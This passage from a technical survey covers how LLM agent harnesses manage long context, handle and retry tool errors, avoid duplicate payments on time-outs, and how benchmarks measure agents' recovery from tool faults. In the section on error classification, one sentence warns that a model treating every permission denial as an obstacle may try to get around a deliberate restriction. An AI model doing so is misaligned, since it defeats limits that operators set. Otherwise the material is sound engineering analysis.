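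Summarising older turns can stop the prompt from growing indefinitely. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the harness summarises 21 turns at a time and keeps the latest 10 unchanged. If each summary takes 1,000 tokens, the prompt in the example run varies between about 11,000 and 21,000 tokens for as long as the run lasts.

Clearing or compressing old outputs loses detail. In *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary experiments that prose and code tolerate heavy compression, but changing one character of a path or identifier can make a later action fail.

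### A staged policy and four window sizes

Fan and colleagues combined all three methods in one policy, which runs after every turn:

1. The harness adds the new turn to the history. If the model has asked for a stored output through a tool called `recall_event`, the harness puts that output back as well.
2. It protects the starting instructions and the most recent turns. The recent part has a budget of 30% of the usable window and always covers at least two turns.
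3. If the history has reached the *soft threshold*, 60% of the usable window, the harness saves each bulky observation in the unprotected middle to a file and leaves a placeholder.
4. If the history is still at or above the *hard threshold*, 85%, the model summarises the oldest turns in the middle.

Elision comes first because it takes almost no computation, while a summary needs another model call. If the example run has 32,000 usable tokens and its 300-token observations count as bulky, the harness starts eliding after 29 turns and writes its first summary after 77. Without elision, it would need a summary after 45 turns.

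Fan and colleagues compared this staged policy with no management, elision alone, elision with recall, and summarising alone. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion) on the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows each policy's gain over no management in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

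| Context window | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have overflowed the context window. Without management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 61.0% and 12.1%. No managed run overflowed at any window size. In the smallest window, unmanaged SWE-bench runs had median lengths of only 20 to 30 turns, and most ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code.

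The benefit of context management varied widely between models. With a 32,000-token window, it raised the share of SWE-bench issues solved by the largest Nemotron from 6.4% to between 51% and 58%, depending on the policy, and by the smallest from 9.4% to between 21% and 24%. The lack of management probably hurt the large model more because it works for longer. Its median run in the largest window took over 70 turns, compared with about 40 for the small one. With 128,000 tokens, management still added 6 percentage points for the largest Nemotron, but almost nothing for the smallest or for Mistral.

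The four managed policies solved similar numbers of tasks. The staged policy was cheapest in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. However, Fan and colleagues list a single input price per model, so their costs apparently leave out the discount for cached tokens, which elision reduces.

The recall tool made no visible difference to the number of tasks solved. Agents solved more tasks with elision and recall than with elision alone in 15 comparisons, fewer in 14 and the same number in 3. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no agent used it. Average use fell from 0.54 calls per task in the smallest context window to 0.007 in the largest. The smallest Nemotron model used recall most, at 4.3 calls per task on Terminal-Bench, and solved three fewer tasks than it did without the tool.

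Agents may still have needed the old outputs. A coding agent can usually read the file again or rerun the command, and may be more likely to do that than to ask for a stored copy.

### When the agent reads a different file

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found that ignoring a saved output does more harm if the agent then relies on a worse source. They used PHREEQC, which simulates the chemistry of water and minerals and can print a report of more than 800,000 characters. Their test had 158 multiple-choice questions, left after they removed 42 defective ones from an existing set. Most ask for a number from a simulation, and the wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent has to run the program to answer.

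With *inline* delivery, the harness put the report into the observation, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary. With *file* delivery, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers. The agent could also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits than the report gives.

| Model | File runs with the report unopened | Chose a wrong, truncated value when one was on offer | Accuracy, file minus inline |
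|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53% | 19 of 27 | −11.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 26 of 35 | −7.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 15 of 31 | Within 1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 1 of 35 | Within 1 point |

Claude Opus 4.6 also showed no detectable loss, but Zhang and colleagues had too few of its logs to say which files it read.

One question asks for the pH after adding sulphuric acid to pure water. GPT-5.1 set up the simulation correctly and had it write the pH to a separate file. The table of contents pointed to the right section of the report, where line 120 gives the pH as 2.751. The model never opened the report and instead read the separate file, which contains 2.75065, and chose 2.750.

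In another run, a model wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". It had cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. The correct result to three decimals is 2.751, because the remaining 0.00065 is more than half of 0.001.

PHREEQC always gives the same result for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations from the logs to find out where such runs went wrong. They checked whether the agent had computed the right value, seen it, and given it as its answer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often whether or not the output was delivered in files. With files, they saw the value less often, and when they did see it, they gave it as their answer less often.

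The 7.9-point drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues corrected for testing five models. The two conditions also had slightly different prompts, and the inline one discouraged extra file reads. A second experiment removed both problems. For each of 131 questions, the researchers stopped a GPT-5.2 run right after its first successful simulation and continued it from that point, once with the report inline and once with the table of contents. Both versions had the same prompt and files, and neither could run another simulation. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% with inline delivery and 61.8% with files, a loss of 9.4 points with an uncertainty range of 4.6 to 14.5.

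They then tried two additions to the instructions. In the first, they told the agent that the report held the authoritative values, already printed at the right precision, and told it not to answer from its own files. In the second, they explained how to round and did not name any file.

| GPT-5.2 with file delivery | Report unopened | Chose the truncated value | Right answer after seeing the right value |
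|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 57% | 11 of 15 | 83.5% |
| Advice on rounding | 55% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% |
| Report named as authoritative | 0% | No such cases | 98.8% |

The rounding advice failed because the agent still read the file with the extra digits and cut them off instead of rounding. An agent that reads 2.751 in the report doesn't need to round it. Some agents' own files also contained a different quantity from the one in the question, which no rounding rule could fix. If every truncated answer had counted as correct, GPT-5.1 would still have lost 8.5 points.

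Naming the report brought GPT-5.2 back to its inline accuracy. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but remained about five below its inline level. GPT-5.4 also gained about eight points, although file delivery had not lowered its score. Its simulations had produced the right value more often with file delivery, which offset the harm from reading the wrong file and hid it in the final score.

A harness can get much the same benefit without any tool-specific information by pasting in every report under 100,000 characters and using a file only for longer ones. This raised accuracy over plain file delivery by 4.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.0 points for GPT-5.1.

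The size of these losses depends on an unusual setup: two files hold the same value at different precision, and the last digit decides the answer. Zhang and colleagues also ran the GPT models without setting a reasoning effort level, so more explicit reasoning might reduce the problem. But agents often write their own extracts of long outputs, and a developer can check the logs to see which file an agent read before answering.

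### Masking compared with summarising

A summary takes an extra model call, so it should preserve something useful that a placeholder doesn't. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether it does on SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent with five model configurations and a limit of 250 turns. In their preliminary runs, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, which favours masking, where placeholders replace old observations.

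Masking and summaries each cut the cost per task by at least 40% in four of the five configurations. In the fifth, most runs ended before the harness had much to remove. Masking was cheapest in four configurations, and summaries never solved significantly more tasks. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model, the agent solved 53.4% of tasks at $1.29 each without either method, 54.8% at $0.61 with masking, and 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries.

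Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither masking nor summaries significantly lower the solve rate. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned on, their results show statistically significant drops from 40.4% to 36.4% with masking and to 31.4% with summaries.

Runs also tended to be longer with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took 52 turns on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with no management. Qwen3-Coder took 13% more turns with summaries than with masking. By contrast, masking lengthened the runs of Qwen3-32B without thinking by 13%, and this was the only configuration where summaries were cheaper.

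Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. This is plausible, since a list of completed steps looks more promising than ten failed test runs, but they did not test it. When they prompted the summariser to criticise the agent's work and point out loops, the agent solved no more tasks and its runs became even longer.

Summaries can also add errors, whereas a placeholder can't contain a false claim about what a tool returned. In 29 of 35 failed runs in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary, and no earlier tool output supported 22 of those entries. The 35 runs came from only ten scenarios, so the exact share means little.

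A weakness of masking is that $M$ needs tuning for each harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved to OpenHands, a window of 10 turns made results much worse, and they needed 58 turns to match summarising. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed edits in the history, while SWE-agent removes them, so 10 turns of OpenHands history contain less useful work.

They also combined the methods, masking old observations throughout and summarising only every 43 turns. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone, but they tested it on only 50 tasks. Reusing the settings from the separate methods made the combination more expensive, so it has to be tuned separately.

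Removing old text can improve an agent's performance. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that entered expenses into business software did better with only its last five tool calls in context than with the full history. The old observations described earlier states of the form, and an agent that relied on them could fill in the wrong values.

### Deletion, repeated reads and cached tokens

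In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a reducer called AgentDiet for Trae Agent, an open-source coding harness. They had first given the agent a tool for erasing its own old steps, but the models often continued the task without using it, even when explicitly told to. AgentDiet therefore uses a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, to remove useless, repeated or outdated text from a step once it is two turns old, if it is longer than 500 tokens.

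The table compares AgentDiet with two crude alternatives under the same rules for age and length. The agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, and each total includes the cost of the reducer.

| Method | Cost relative to no reduction | Tasks solved (of 100) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1.000 | 65 | 39.7 |
| AgentDiet | 0.784 | 65 | 38.9 |
| Deleting a random 75% | 0.794 | 64 | 45.0 |
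| Deleting everything | 0.655 | 58 | 45.4 |

Random deletion nearly matched AgentDiet on both cost and number of tasks solved. AgentDiet's main advantage was that it saved the agent about six steps per task. Deleting everything cost the least but solved seven fewer of the 100 tasks, a difference that could be partly due to chance. On other tasks, AgentDiet lowered the total cost by 21% to 36% without a clear change in the number solved.

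A larger study gives less encouraging results. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, ran the same 100 tasks through Trae Agent and a simpler harness, Mini-SWE-agent, for 9,400 runs in total. Trae Agent solved 32 fewer tasks when they deleted every turn older than two turns, compared with seven fewer in the smaller study. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and allowed 200 turns instead of 50. They also deleted short turns, which AgentDiet's rules protect.

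The effect depended heavily on which type of text was deleted. After the two-turn delay, deleting the model's old reasoning never significantly reduced the number of solved tasks. Deleting all old tool outputs reduced the number of tasks Trae Agent solved only slightly, from about 75 to 70, but its median run became 73% longer and 29 of the 100 runs hit the turn limit.

Much of the extra work was rereading. In some settings the harness chose at random which outputs to delete, so the deletion caused any difference in how agents treated deleted and kept outputs. Agents fetched deleted outputs again 1.5 to 5 times as often as kept ones. Even without deletion, agents typically reread something after 6 turns in Mini-SWE-agent and 12 in Trae Agent, so deleting outputs after two turns is probably too soon.

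Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that 26 of the 42 settings that delayed deletion were cheaper than no deletion if every input token cost the same, but none was cheaper if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

The example run shows why. At turn 100, elision with $M = 10$ has cut the prompt from 54,500 tokens to 29,580. But the newest placeholder changes the text eleven turns back, so the provider must process the 5,020 tokens from that point on again at full price:

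$$\text{with elision: } 0.1 \times 24{,}560 + 5{,}020 = 7{,}476 \qquad \text{without: } 0.1 \times 54{,}000 + 500 = 5{,}900$$

The elided prompt is almost half as long but costs 27% more. If cached tokens cost a quarter of the full price, elision is cheaper, at 11,160 against 14,000. Xiao and colleagues list that ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lindenbauer and colleagues priced Qwen3-32B without any cache discount, which probably explains part of the large savings in *The Complexity Trap*.

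A harness can limit the damage by clearing many observations at once and then leaving the history alone for a while. The soft threshold in Fan and colleagues' policy does this at first, but in the 32,000-token example, the history stays so close to the threshold after turn 39 that the harness clears another observation every turn. Clearing down to a lower level each time would help, as long as there is enough left to clear. Saving an output to a file when it arrives avoids the problem because the earlier prompt never changes.

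### Lost records and restarted loops

Suppose the date-bug agent finds the right test folder after its failed attempts, works for another 60 turns, and then has its history summarised. If the summary leaves out both the wrong folder and the right one, the model may guess the wrong one again. The harness's loop detector may not help much, because a detector that checks only the last 20 calls would miss the earlier failures.

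Elision is less likely than summarization to lose the record of a failure. The failed command stays in the history, and a policy that removes only bulky observations will usually keep a one-line error, though it will remove an error in the middle of a long test log. Summaries also build on each other, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, so a failure left out of one summary will be missing from all later ones unless the agent runs into it again.

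The best evidence that missing records cause repetition comes from the *DeLoop* experiment that deleted the record of Qwen3-8B's latest call. A second version used 150 points where the model had gone into a loop. With no record in the prompt, the model repeated the looping call in 43.3% of samples. A single line giving the call and its result reduced this to 17.6%, almost as low as the 15.3% with the full record.

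Over whole runs, keeping such records helped much less. Agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when summaries included a list of past actions, compared with 57.3% with ordinary summaries. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context, so a missing record is only one of several causes of loops. These loops can also involve calls that never failed.

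Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted outputs before the model could read them. When they removed both reasoning and tool outputs, Trae Agent listed the same directory until the turn limit in every run. When they waited two turns before deleting, loops were only slightly more common than normal. When the harness deleted half of the tool output, 6 to 9 runs in 100 repeated one call at least ten times in a row, compared with 2 to 5 without deletion. Mini-SWE-agent hardly ever looped under any setting.

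Other studies found agents redoing work after a summary, though mostly without a controlled comparison:

- In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), failed runs whose summary had left out something critical were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work than other failed runs.
- *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes coding agents that returned to a technical doubt they had already resolved, because no summary recorded the resolution.
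- In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), one group of data-analysis agents repeated calls mainly to recover what the harness had dropped, while another mostly rechecked results that were still in memory. Longer tasks also produced more loops. Since long tasks trigger more summaries as well, a simple correlation between summaries and loops proves little.

These studies concern lost information in general. The closest test of losing the record of a failure is the clean restart in *Feedback That Backfires*, which made loops much more common. However, that test used a very small model, which can also repeat a failed call because the call's text is still in the history.

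Recording a failure may not be enough if the recorded cause is wrong. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents solved visual puzzles on a screen and wrote a summary when they restarted after a failed attempt. In all 24 summaries, they blamed the execution or missing information, such as an absent screenshot. In 15, they wrote instructions to continue or retest the plan that had just failed. They did not propose a different plan in any of the summaries.

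## How tool errors are classified, passed on and retried

The date-bug run ended because the editor raised an exception over a stray space and nothing in the harness caught it. If the harness had passed the error to the model, the model could have removed the space and tried again. For other errors, the harness should sometimes repeat the call without telling the model. In an evaluation, it sometimes has to void the run, discarding the result because the fault had nothing to do with the agent.

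### Where errors come from

A tool call can fail at several points between the model's request and the tool's reply. In the table, a *schema* is the formal description of a tool's arguments, including their names, their types and which ones are required.

| Source | Example | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The arguments aren't valid JSON | Tell the model |
| Arguments that break the schema | A required field is missing | Tell the model which field |
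| Failure inside the tool | A weather service returns an error | Tell the model, after a few silent retries if the cause looks temporary |
| Time-out | Tests haven't finished after 180 seconds | Tell the model; retry silently only if repeating the call is harmless |
| Denied permission | The agent may not write to a folder | Tell the model |
| Fault in the test infrastructure | The container that holds the agent's files crashes | Retry silently if the files are intact; otherwise void the run |

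There are exceptions. If a call is malformed because the model's reply hit its length limit, the harness should request the reply again with a higher limit, as Anthropic advises. If a permission is missing because the evaluator set up the task wrongly, the harness should void the run, because it provides no evidence about the agent.

An error message often doesn't show what caused the error. "Connection refused" may mean that the agent forgot to start its database, which is the agent's problem, or that the evaluator's network failed, which shouldn't count against the model. The harness can check the infrastructure by running a trivial command in the container. If that fails too, the infrastructure is probably at fault.

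### Catching errors before they take effect

Some errors are easier to prevent than to recover from. A harness that checks the arguments against the schema will catch a missing field before the tool runs.

The harness can also check an edit before saving it. It applies the edit to a copy of the file, runs a parser on the copy, and replaces the original only if the parser finds no new syntax error. Otherwise it discards the copy and returns the error with its line number. If the date-bug agent drops a closing bracket while editing `dates.py`, the model gets the error immediately and the old file still works. Without the check, the editor would report success, and the mistake would not show up until the next test run, perhaps ten turns later, when every test fails.

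The syntax check should look only for new errors, because the file may already contain the syntax error that the agent has to fix. It will still block a change that needs two edits if the first one leaves the file broken. The agent can combine the two edits into one, or the harness can warn about the error and apply the edit anyway. A syntax check can't detect mistakes in code that parses correctly, such as printing the wrong date.

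The exact-match rule that blocked the date-bug agent's edit is also a check of this kind. It worked as intended, since it prevents the editor from changing the wrong line when the model reproduces the file's text incorrectly.

A person can check actions that can't be undone. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. If the person denies a call, the harness should return the refusal to the model as an observation. Otherwise, the model may treat the missing result as a fault and try again.

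### Four kinds of error

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the correct next action rather than by source, because an error's source doesn't determine what the agent should do next.

| Kind | Example message | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | "HTTP 503: service unavailable" | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | "old_string must not be empty" | Change the arguments and call again |
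| Unrecoverable | "HTTP 403: token required" | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | "No such file: settings.yaml" | Depends on the context |

The numbers are standard codes in a web server's reply, and `old_string` is the text an editor should replace. The missing-file error is ambiguous because the agent may have the wrong path, may need to run a build that creates the file, or may have a task that is impossible without it. A non-zero exit code is also ambiguous, since a failed test can produce one even though the tool worked correctly and the agent learned something useful.

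Woo and colleagues built this classification into an *inference engine*, the software that runs a model and turns each conversation into the model's input. The engine first looks for error flags, then applies rules for known agents, and then checks for standard error prefixes. It classifies each error by its wording. If the developer turns the feature on, the engine adds a sentence of guidance to the first three kinds of error and leaves ambiguous ones unchanged, which is sensible because a log can contain the word "error" many times without anything having failed. The engine classified all 75 of the researchers' test cases as expected. This confirms that the rules work as written but doesn't measure how often they misclassify errors in ordinary use.

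The same message can also indicate different kinds of error in different runs. A 403 error is fixable if the user has given the agent a token that it did not send. A 503 error stops being transient if the service stays down all day.

Denied permissions are harder to classify. Woo and colleagues class them as unrecoverable, whereas UK AISI describes them as possibly recoverable, because the model could read a different file or try a different command. Both can be right, since the model may still be able to complete the task even if that call can't succeed. But a model that treats every denial as an obstacle may try to get around a deliberate restriction, so the error message should make clear whether the restriction is deliberate. Wording and placement matter for other errors too. Woo and colleagues found that a model may react differently to the same feedback if the harness puts it in another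 part of the conversation.

### Error flags

A harness that has only the text of an observation must guess whether the call failed. Most interfaces therefore include a flag.

MCP reports errors in two ways. A *protocol error* replaces the tool's result with an error code and a message, for example when the requested tool doesn't exist. A *tool execution error* arrives as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. In the specification's example, a flight search fails because the departure date is in the past, and the message gives the current date so that the model can correct its call.

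Under the specification, harnesses should show the model tool execution errors and may show it protocol errors, which models are less likely to be able to fix. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for people who write tools in TypeScript, states that protocol errors never reach the model, but in practice this depends on the harness. Hiding protocol errors seems a mistake when the model has misspelt a tool's name, because it could probably correct the name if the harness listed the available tools.

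Invalid arguments used to count as protocol errors. A proposal to clarify the MCP specification reclassified them as tool execution errors, with the example of a flight booking for a past date. Under the old classification, a harness that hides protocol errors from the model would also have hidden the problem with the date. Requests that break MCP's own format remain protocol errors, which makes sense because the harness writes that part of the request and the model can't fix it.

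In the TypeScript library, an exception inside a tool becomes a tool execution error, and the model receives its text as the observation. If the model requests a note that doesn't exist, the guide's example tool for reading notes returns the names of those that do, so the model can pick one. Another tool, for deleting notes, reports only "no such note", so the model has to guess or search.

Anthropic's interface has a similar flag, `is_error`. Anthropic's guide *Handle tool calls* illustrates it with a weather service that is down and a call without a location. After an invalid call, Claude usually makes two or three corrected attempts before it apologises to the user. The Chinese edition of the guide advises developers to limit retries in their own loop as well. In OpenAI's Agents API, the developer's code returns `success: false` with an error message, according to OpenAI's *Functions*.

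None of these flags identifies the kind of error. The same flag could mark a 503 response or an empty argument, so the model or the harness still has to read the message. The flags are useful for counting failures. Fan and colleagues' rule for ending runs counts failed calls, and it would miss a failure that a tool returned as ordinary text, as ConnectOnion's shell tool did.

### Errors the model sees and errors that end the run

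By default, Inspect reports five types of error that UK AISI expects in normal use to the model: time-outs, denied permissions, binary data where the tool expected text, outputs above the size limit, and `ToolError`, which a tool's author raises to send the model a message. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to the container, fails the sample.

Tool developers can change which errors reach the model. One example in UK AISI's guide catches a time-out during decoding and raises a different error, so that the sample fails and the model never sees the time-out. This suits a tool that could time out only if the evaluator's own equipment were broken. The guide doesn't list missing-file errors among those that go to the model, although a later passage implies that the model sees them too. A developer can make sure it does by catching the error and raising `ToolError`.

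By default, one failed sample stops the whole evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, an evaluator can instead tolerate a certain number or share of failures, rerun the failed samples, or score them in the state they had reached. The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a bug in an agent crashes half of its attempts, and it solves the task in 60% of the others:

- If the evaluator counts crashes as failures, the agent scores 30%.
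- If the evaluator reruns each crashed attempt once and counts a second crash as a failure, it scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 45%.
- If the evaluator drops the crashed attempts, it scores 60%.

Reruns are harmless when crashes are random, but here the agent gets a second try specifically when it did badly. UK AISI warns of this effect and recommends checking whether the results of rerun samples differ significantly from the rest. Faults can also occur after the run, such as when a model that grades the answers gives no usable verdict. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* provides a separate "unscored" result for this case, so the evaluator doesn't have to mark the answer wrong.

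Agent frameworks differ in which tool errors they pass to the model. The OpenAI Agents SDK passes each exception in a tool to an error function, which writes a message for the model. Developers can replace this function, or disable it so that the exception reaches their code. If a replacement returns "Server error, please try again later" for every exception, a wrong customer number will look like a transient error, and the model may send the same number again.

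The SDK also turns time-outs into messages by default. In Pydantic's agent library, if a tool has no time-out setting and raises a time-out error itself, the error normally ends the run unless the developer converts it into one meant for the model. The same slow tool could therefore end the whole task in Pydantic's library but use up only one turn with the SDK.

### Silent retries and backoff

A silent retry repeats a failed call before any error reaches the model. It adds nothing to the history and keeps the model from drawing the wrong conclusion from a brief fault, such as rewriting half a program because one download failed. When the model's own provider is overloaded, a silent retry is the only option, because the model can't be reached to handle the error. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries such failures up to ten times before it shows the user an error.

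Immediate retries can overload a struggling service, so harnesses usually wait longer after each failure, a method called *exponential backoff*. With a first delay $d_0$, a growth factor $b$ and a maximum delay $d_{\max}$, the wait before retry $n$, counting from zero, is

$$d_n = \min(d_{\max},\ d_0\, b^n)$$

LangChain's retry middleware, code that wraps each tool call, sets $d_0$ = 1 second, $b$ = 2 and $d_{\max}$ = 60 seconds. It allows two retries, so a failing tool gets three attempts with waits of about one and two seconds. If each attempt fails immediately, a ten-second outage will outlast all three. With five retries, the waits would total 31 seconds. The middleware also randomly varies each delay by up to 25%, so that a hundred parallel runs that hit the same rate limit don't retry at the same moment.

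When the retries run out, the middleware sends the model an error message by default. The developer can have it stop the agent instead.

By default, LangChain's middleware retries every exception that it can't classify. An error caused by a bad argument may therefore occur three times before the error is reported to the model. A developer can restrict retries to network errors, but then any other exception bypasses the middleware, including the step that turns it into a message. Unless something else catches it, an exception caused by a bad argument would then stop the agent. LangChain offers separate middleware for tool errors, which could handle these exceptions.

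AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists using a single retry policy for all tools as a common mistake, because it retries permanent failures too many times and temporary ones too few. AWS also warns against running without an automatic cutoff to stop calls to a tool that keeps timing out.

Retries can multiply when several layers of software each have their own. If a network library, a tool and the harness each make three attempts, one tool call can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Temporal, which makes a platform for long-running programs, tells developers to switch off the model library's retries so that only one layer handles them. Retries also take time that isn't reported to the model. Three attempts that each time out after 180 seconds take more than nine minutes, but they count as one turn, and a loop detector that monitors the model's calls will register only one call. The harness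 should log every attempt so that an engineer can trace the delay.

Silent retries can't help with fixable errors because they send the same arguments each time. Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* (Agent Development Kit) gives the model structured guidance after a tool fails, so the model can work out what went wrong and correct the call. By default, the plugin allows three extra attempts per tool, then raises an exception. Developers can turn the exception off, which is useful if the agent could finish the task without that tool. They can also count failures across all users instead of within one request, but then one user's failures may use up another's attempts.

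### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 1043, for $480, through a payment tool with a 30-second time-out. The harness sends the request, and the payment company transfers the money two seconds later. The company's reply gets lost, so the harness records a time-out after 30 seconds.

The harness can't distinguish a lost reply from a request that never arrived or one that is still in progress. As Woo and colleagues point out, a time-out alone doesn't prove that the operation failed. If the harness treats the error as transient and silently retries twice, and both of those replies are also lost, the company will transfer $1,440 in total.

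A retry is safe if the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, while transferring $480 is not. A payment company can make transfers idempotent by accepting a unique key with each request. It stores the key with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored outcome without transferring the money again.

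This works only if every attempt at the same payment carries the same key. The tool call's ID works for silent retries, but if the time-out is returned to the model and it calls the tool again, the new call will have a new ID. Using the invoice number as the key avoids this problem. A key made from the recipient and the amount would also be stable, but it would block next month's payment if that were also $480.

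If the payment company doesn't accept keys, the harness or the agent has to check whether the payment went through before trying again. OpenAI recommends saving the result of every function that has side effects and, if a function may have succeeded without a saved result, checking the outcome before running it again. Here the agent would look up payments for invoice 1043. If it finds none, it should wait and look again before paying, because a slow transfer may appear a minute later.

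The same problem occurs in a sandbox. A script that times out while appending a row to a table may already have added the row. Some sandboxes for Inspect repeat a timed-out command up to twice by default, and UK AISI provides a setting, `timeout_retry=False`, for commands that aren't safe to repeat.

The error message should not state as fact anything the harness has not confirmed. "Payment failed" would be false in this case and could lead the agent to pay again. A better message would be "No reply after 30 seconds. The payment may have gone through. Look up invoice 1043 before trying again."

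## What helps agents recover from tool errors

Researchers measure recovery by breaking a tool on purpose and recording what the agent does next. The fault can be *announced*, meaning the tool returns an error message, or *silent*, meaning it returns a wrong result that looks normal, such as a price that is 40% too high. Better error messages can only help with announced faults, because silent faults don't produce any.

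### Announced and silent faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools for travel, shopping, office work and similar areas. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which combine being announced or silent with being transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call, so a retry works. After a permanent fault, the agent has to switch to another tool or, if there isn't one, stop. If several tools can do the same job, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first, so no agent avoids it by luck.

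The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the strongest models solved. The second number in each pair is the result with a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover.

| Model | No fault | Announced, transient | Announced, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 / 75.5 | 27.0 / 39.5 | 5.8 / 27.8 | 6.0 / 25.3 |
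| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 / 65.3 | 30.0 / 42.5 | 6.8 / 43.3 | 9.0 / 34.0 |

GPT-5.5 solved 70.0% of tasks when there was no fault. Across the four faults, it solved an average of 31.2% with the standard prompt and 43.6% with the warning.

The warning helped a lot, so these models can catch some wrong results if they expect them. Even with the warning, the nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested recovered from 81% of announced transient faults but only 28% of silent ones. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 on recovery.

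An agent may fail to recover from a fault because it didn't notice it or because it noticed and chose the wrong response. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures the two separately. Its test, Loud/Quiet, uses 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) in which a user makes several requests in a row. Each faulty run contains one fault: a time-out, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a silently corrupted value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

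Across six models, agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an announced fault and 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free cases. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when a value was corrupted, they noticed about 44% of the corrupted values, since 0.268 + 0.732 × 0.437 ≈ 0.588.

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. This measure is noisy, because two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with time-outs, renamed parameters or corrupted values each matched about 60% of the time, which is within normal variation. Runs with a missing tool showed the only clear drop, matching 39.9% of the time. The measure misses some errors caused by corrupted values, because the environment's state is still correct if the agent reads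 a wrong number and passes it on to the user.

Adding an instruction to check each result didn't help. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed 59.6% of corrupted values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. The ToolMaze warning was more specific, and some of ToolMaze's wrong results, such as a negative stock count, may be easier to spot.

A more promising approach is to have software check tool results and flag errors that the tools don't report. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Panthi and Abdelfattah in which a monitor added a note to bad results, naming the violated condition and the tools available for recovery. The monitor raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, but it can only catch violations of conditions that someone has specified.

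Loop detectors would rarely have helped in Kraishan's runs. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs with a fault, but with identical arguments in fewer than 2%.

### Harsher tests and a closer look at the repair

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added frequent faults to existing benchmarks. Each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to a maximum number of faults per run. Six kinds of announced fault stopped the call from running, while three silent kinds let it run but altered the result. In some runs the harness also blocked one tool throughout, so the agent had to find another way to do the task.

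Seven models did worse in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 points. The two strongest models were MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7. On telecom support tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 91.2% to 71.1% and GLM-4.7 from 89.5% to 68.4%. On BFCL, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 81.5% to 54.5% and GLM-4.7 from 77.5% to 38.5%. Few real services fail this often, so these stress-test results don't predict how far scores would drop in ordinary use. The scores also don't cover cases where every route is blocked, because the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping.

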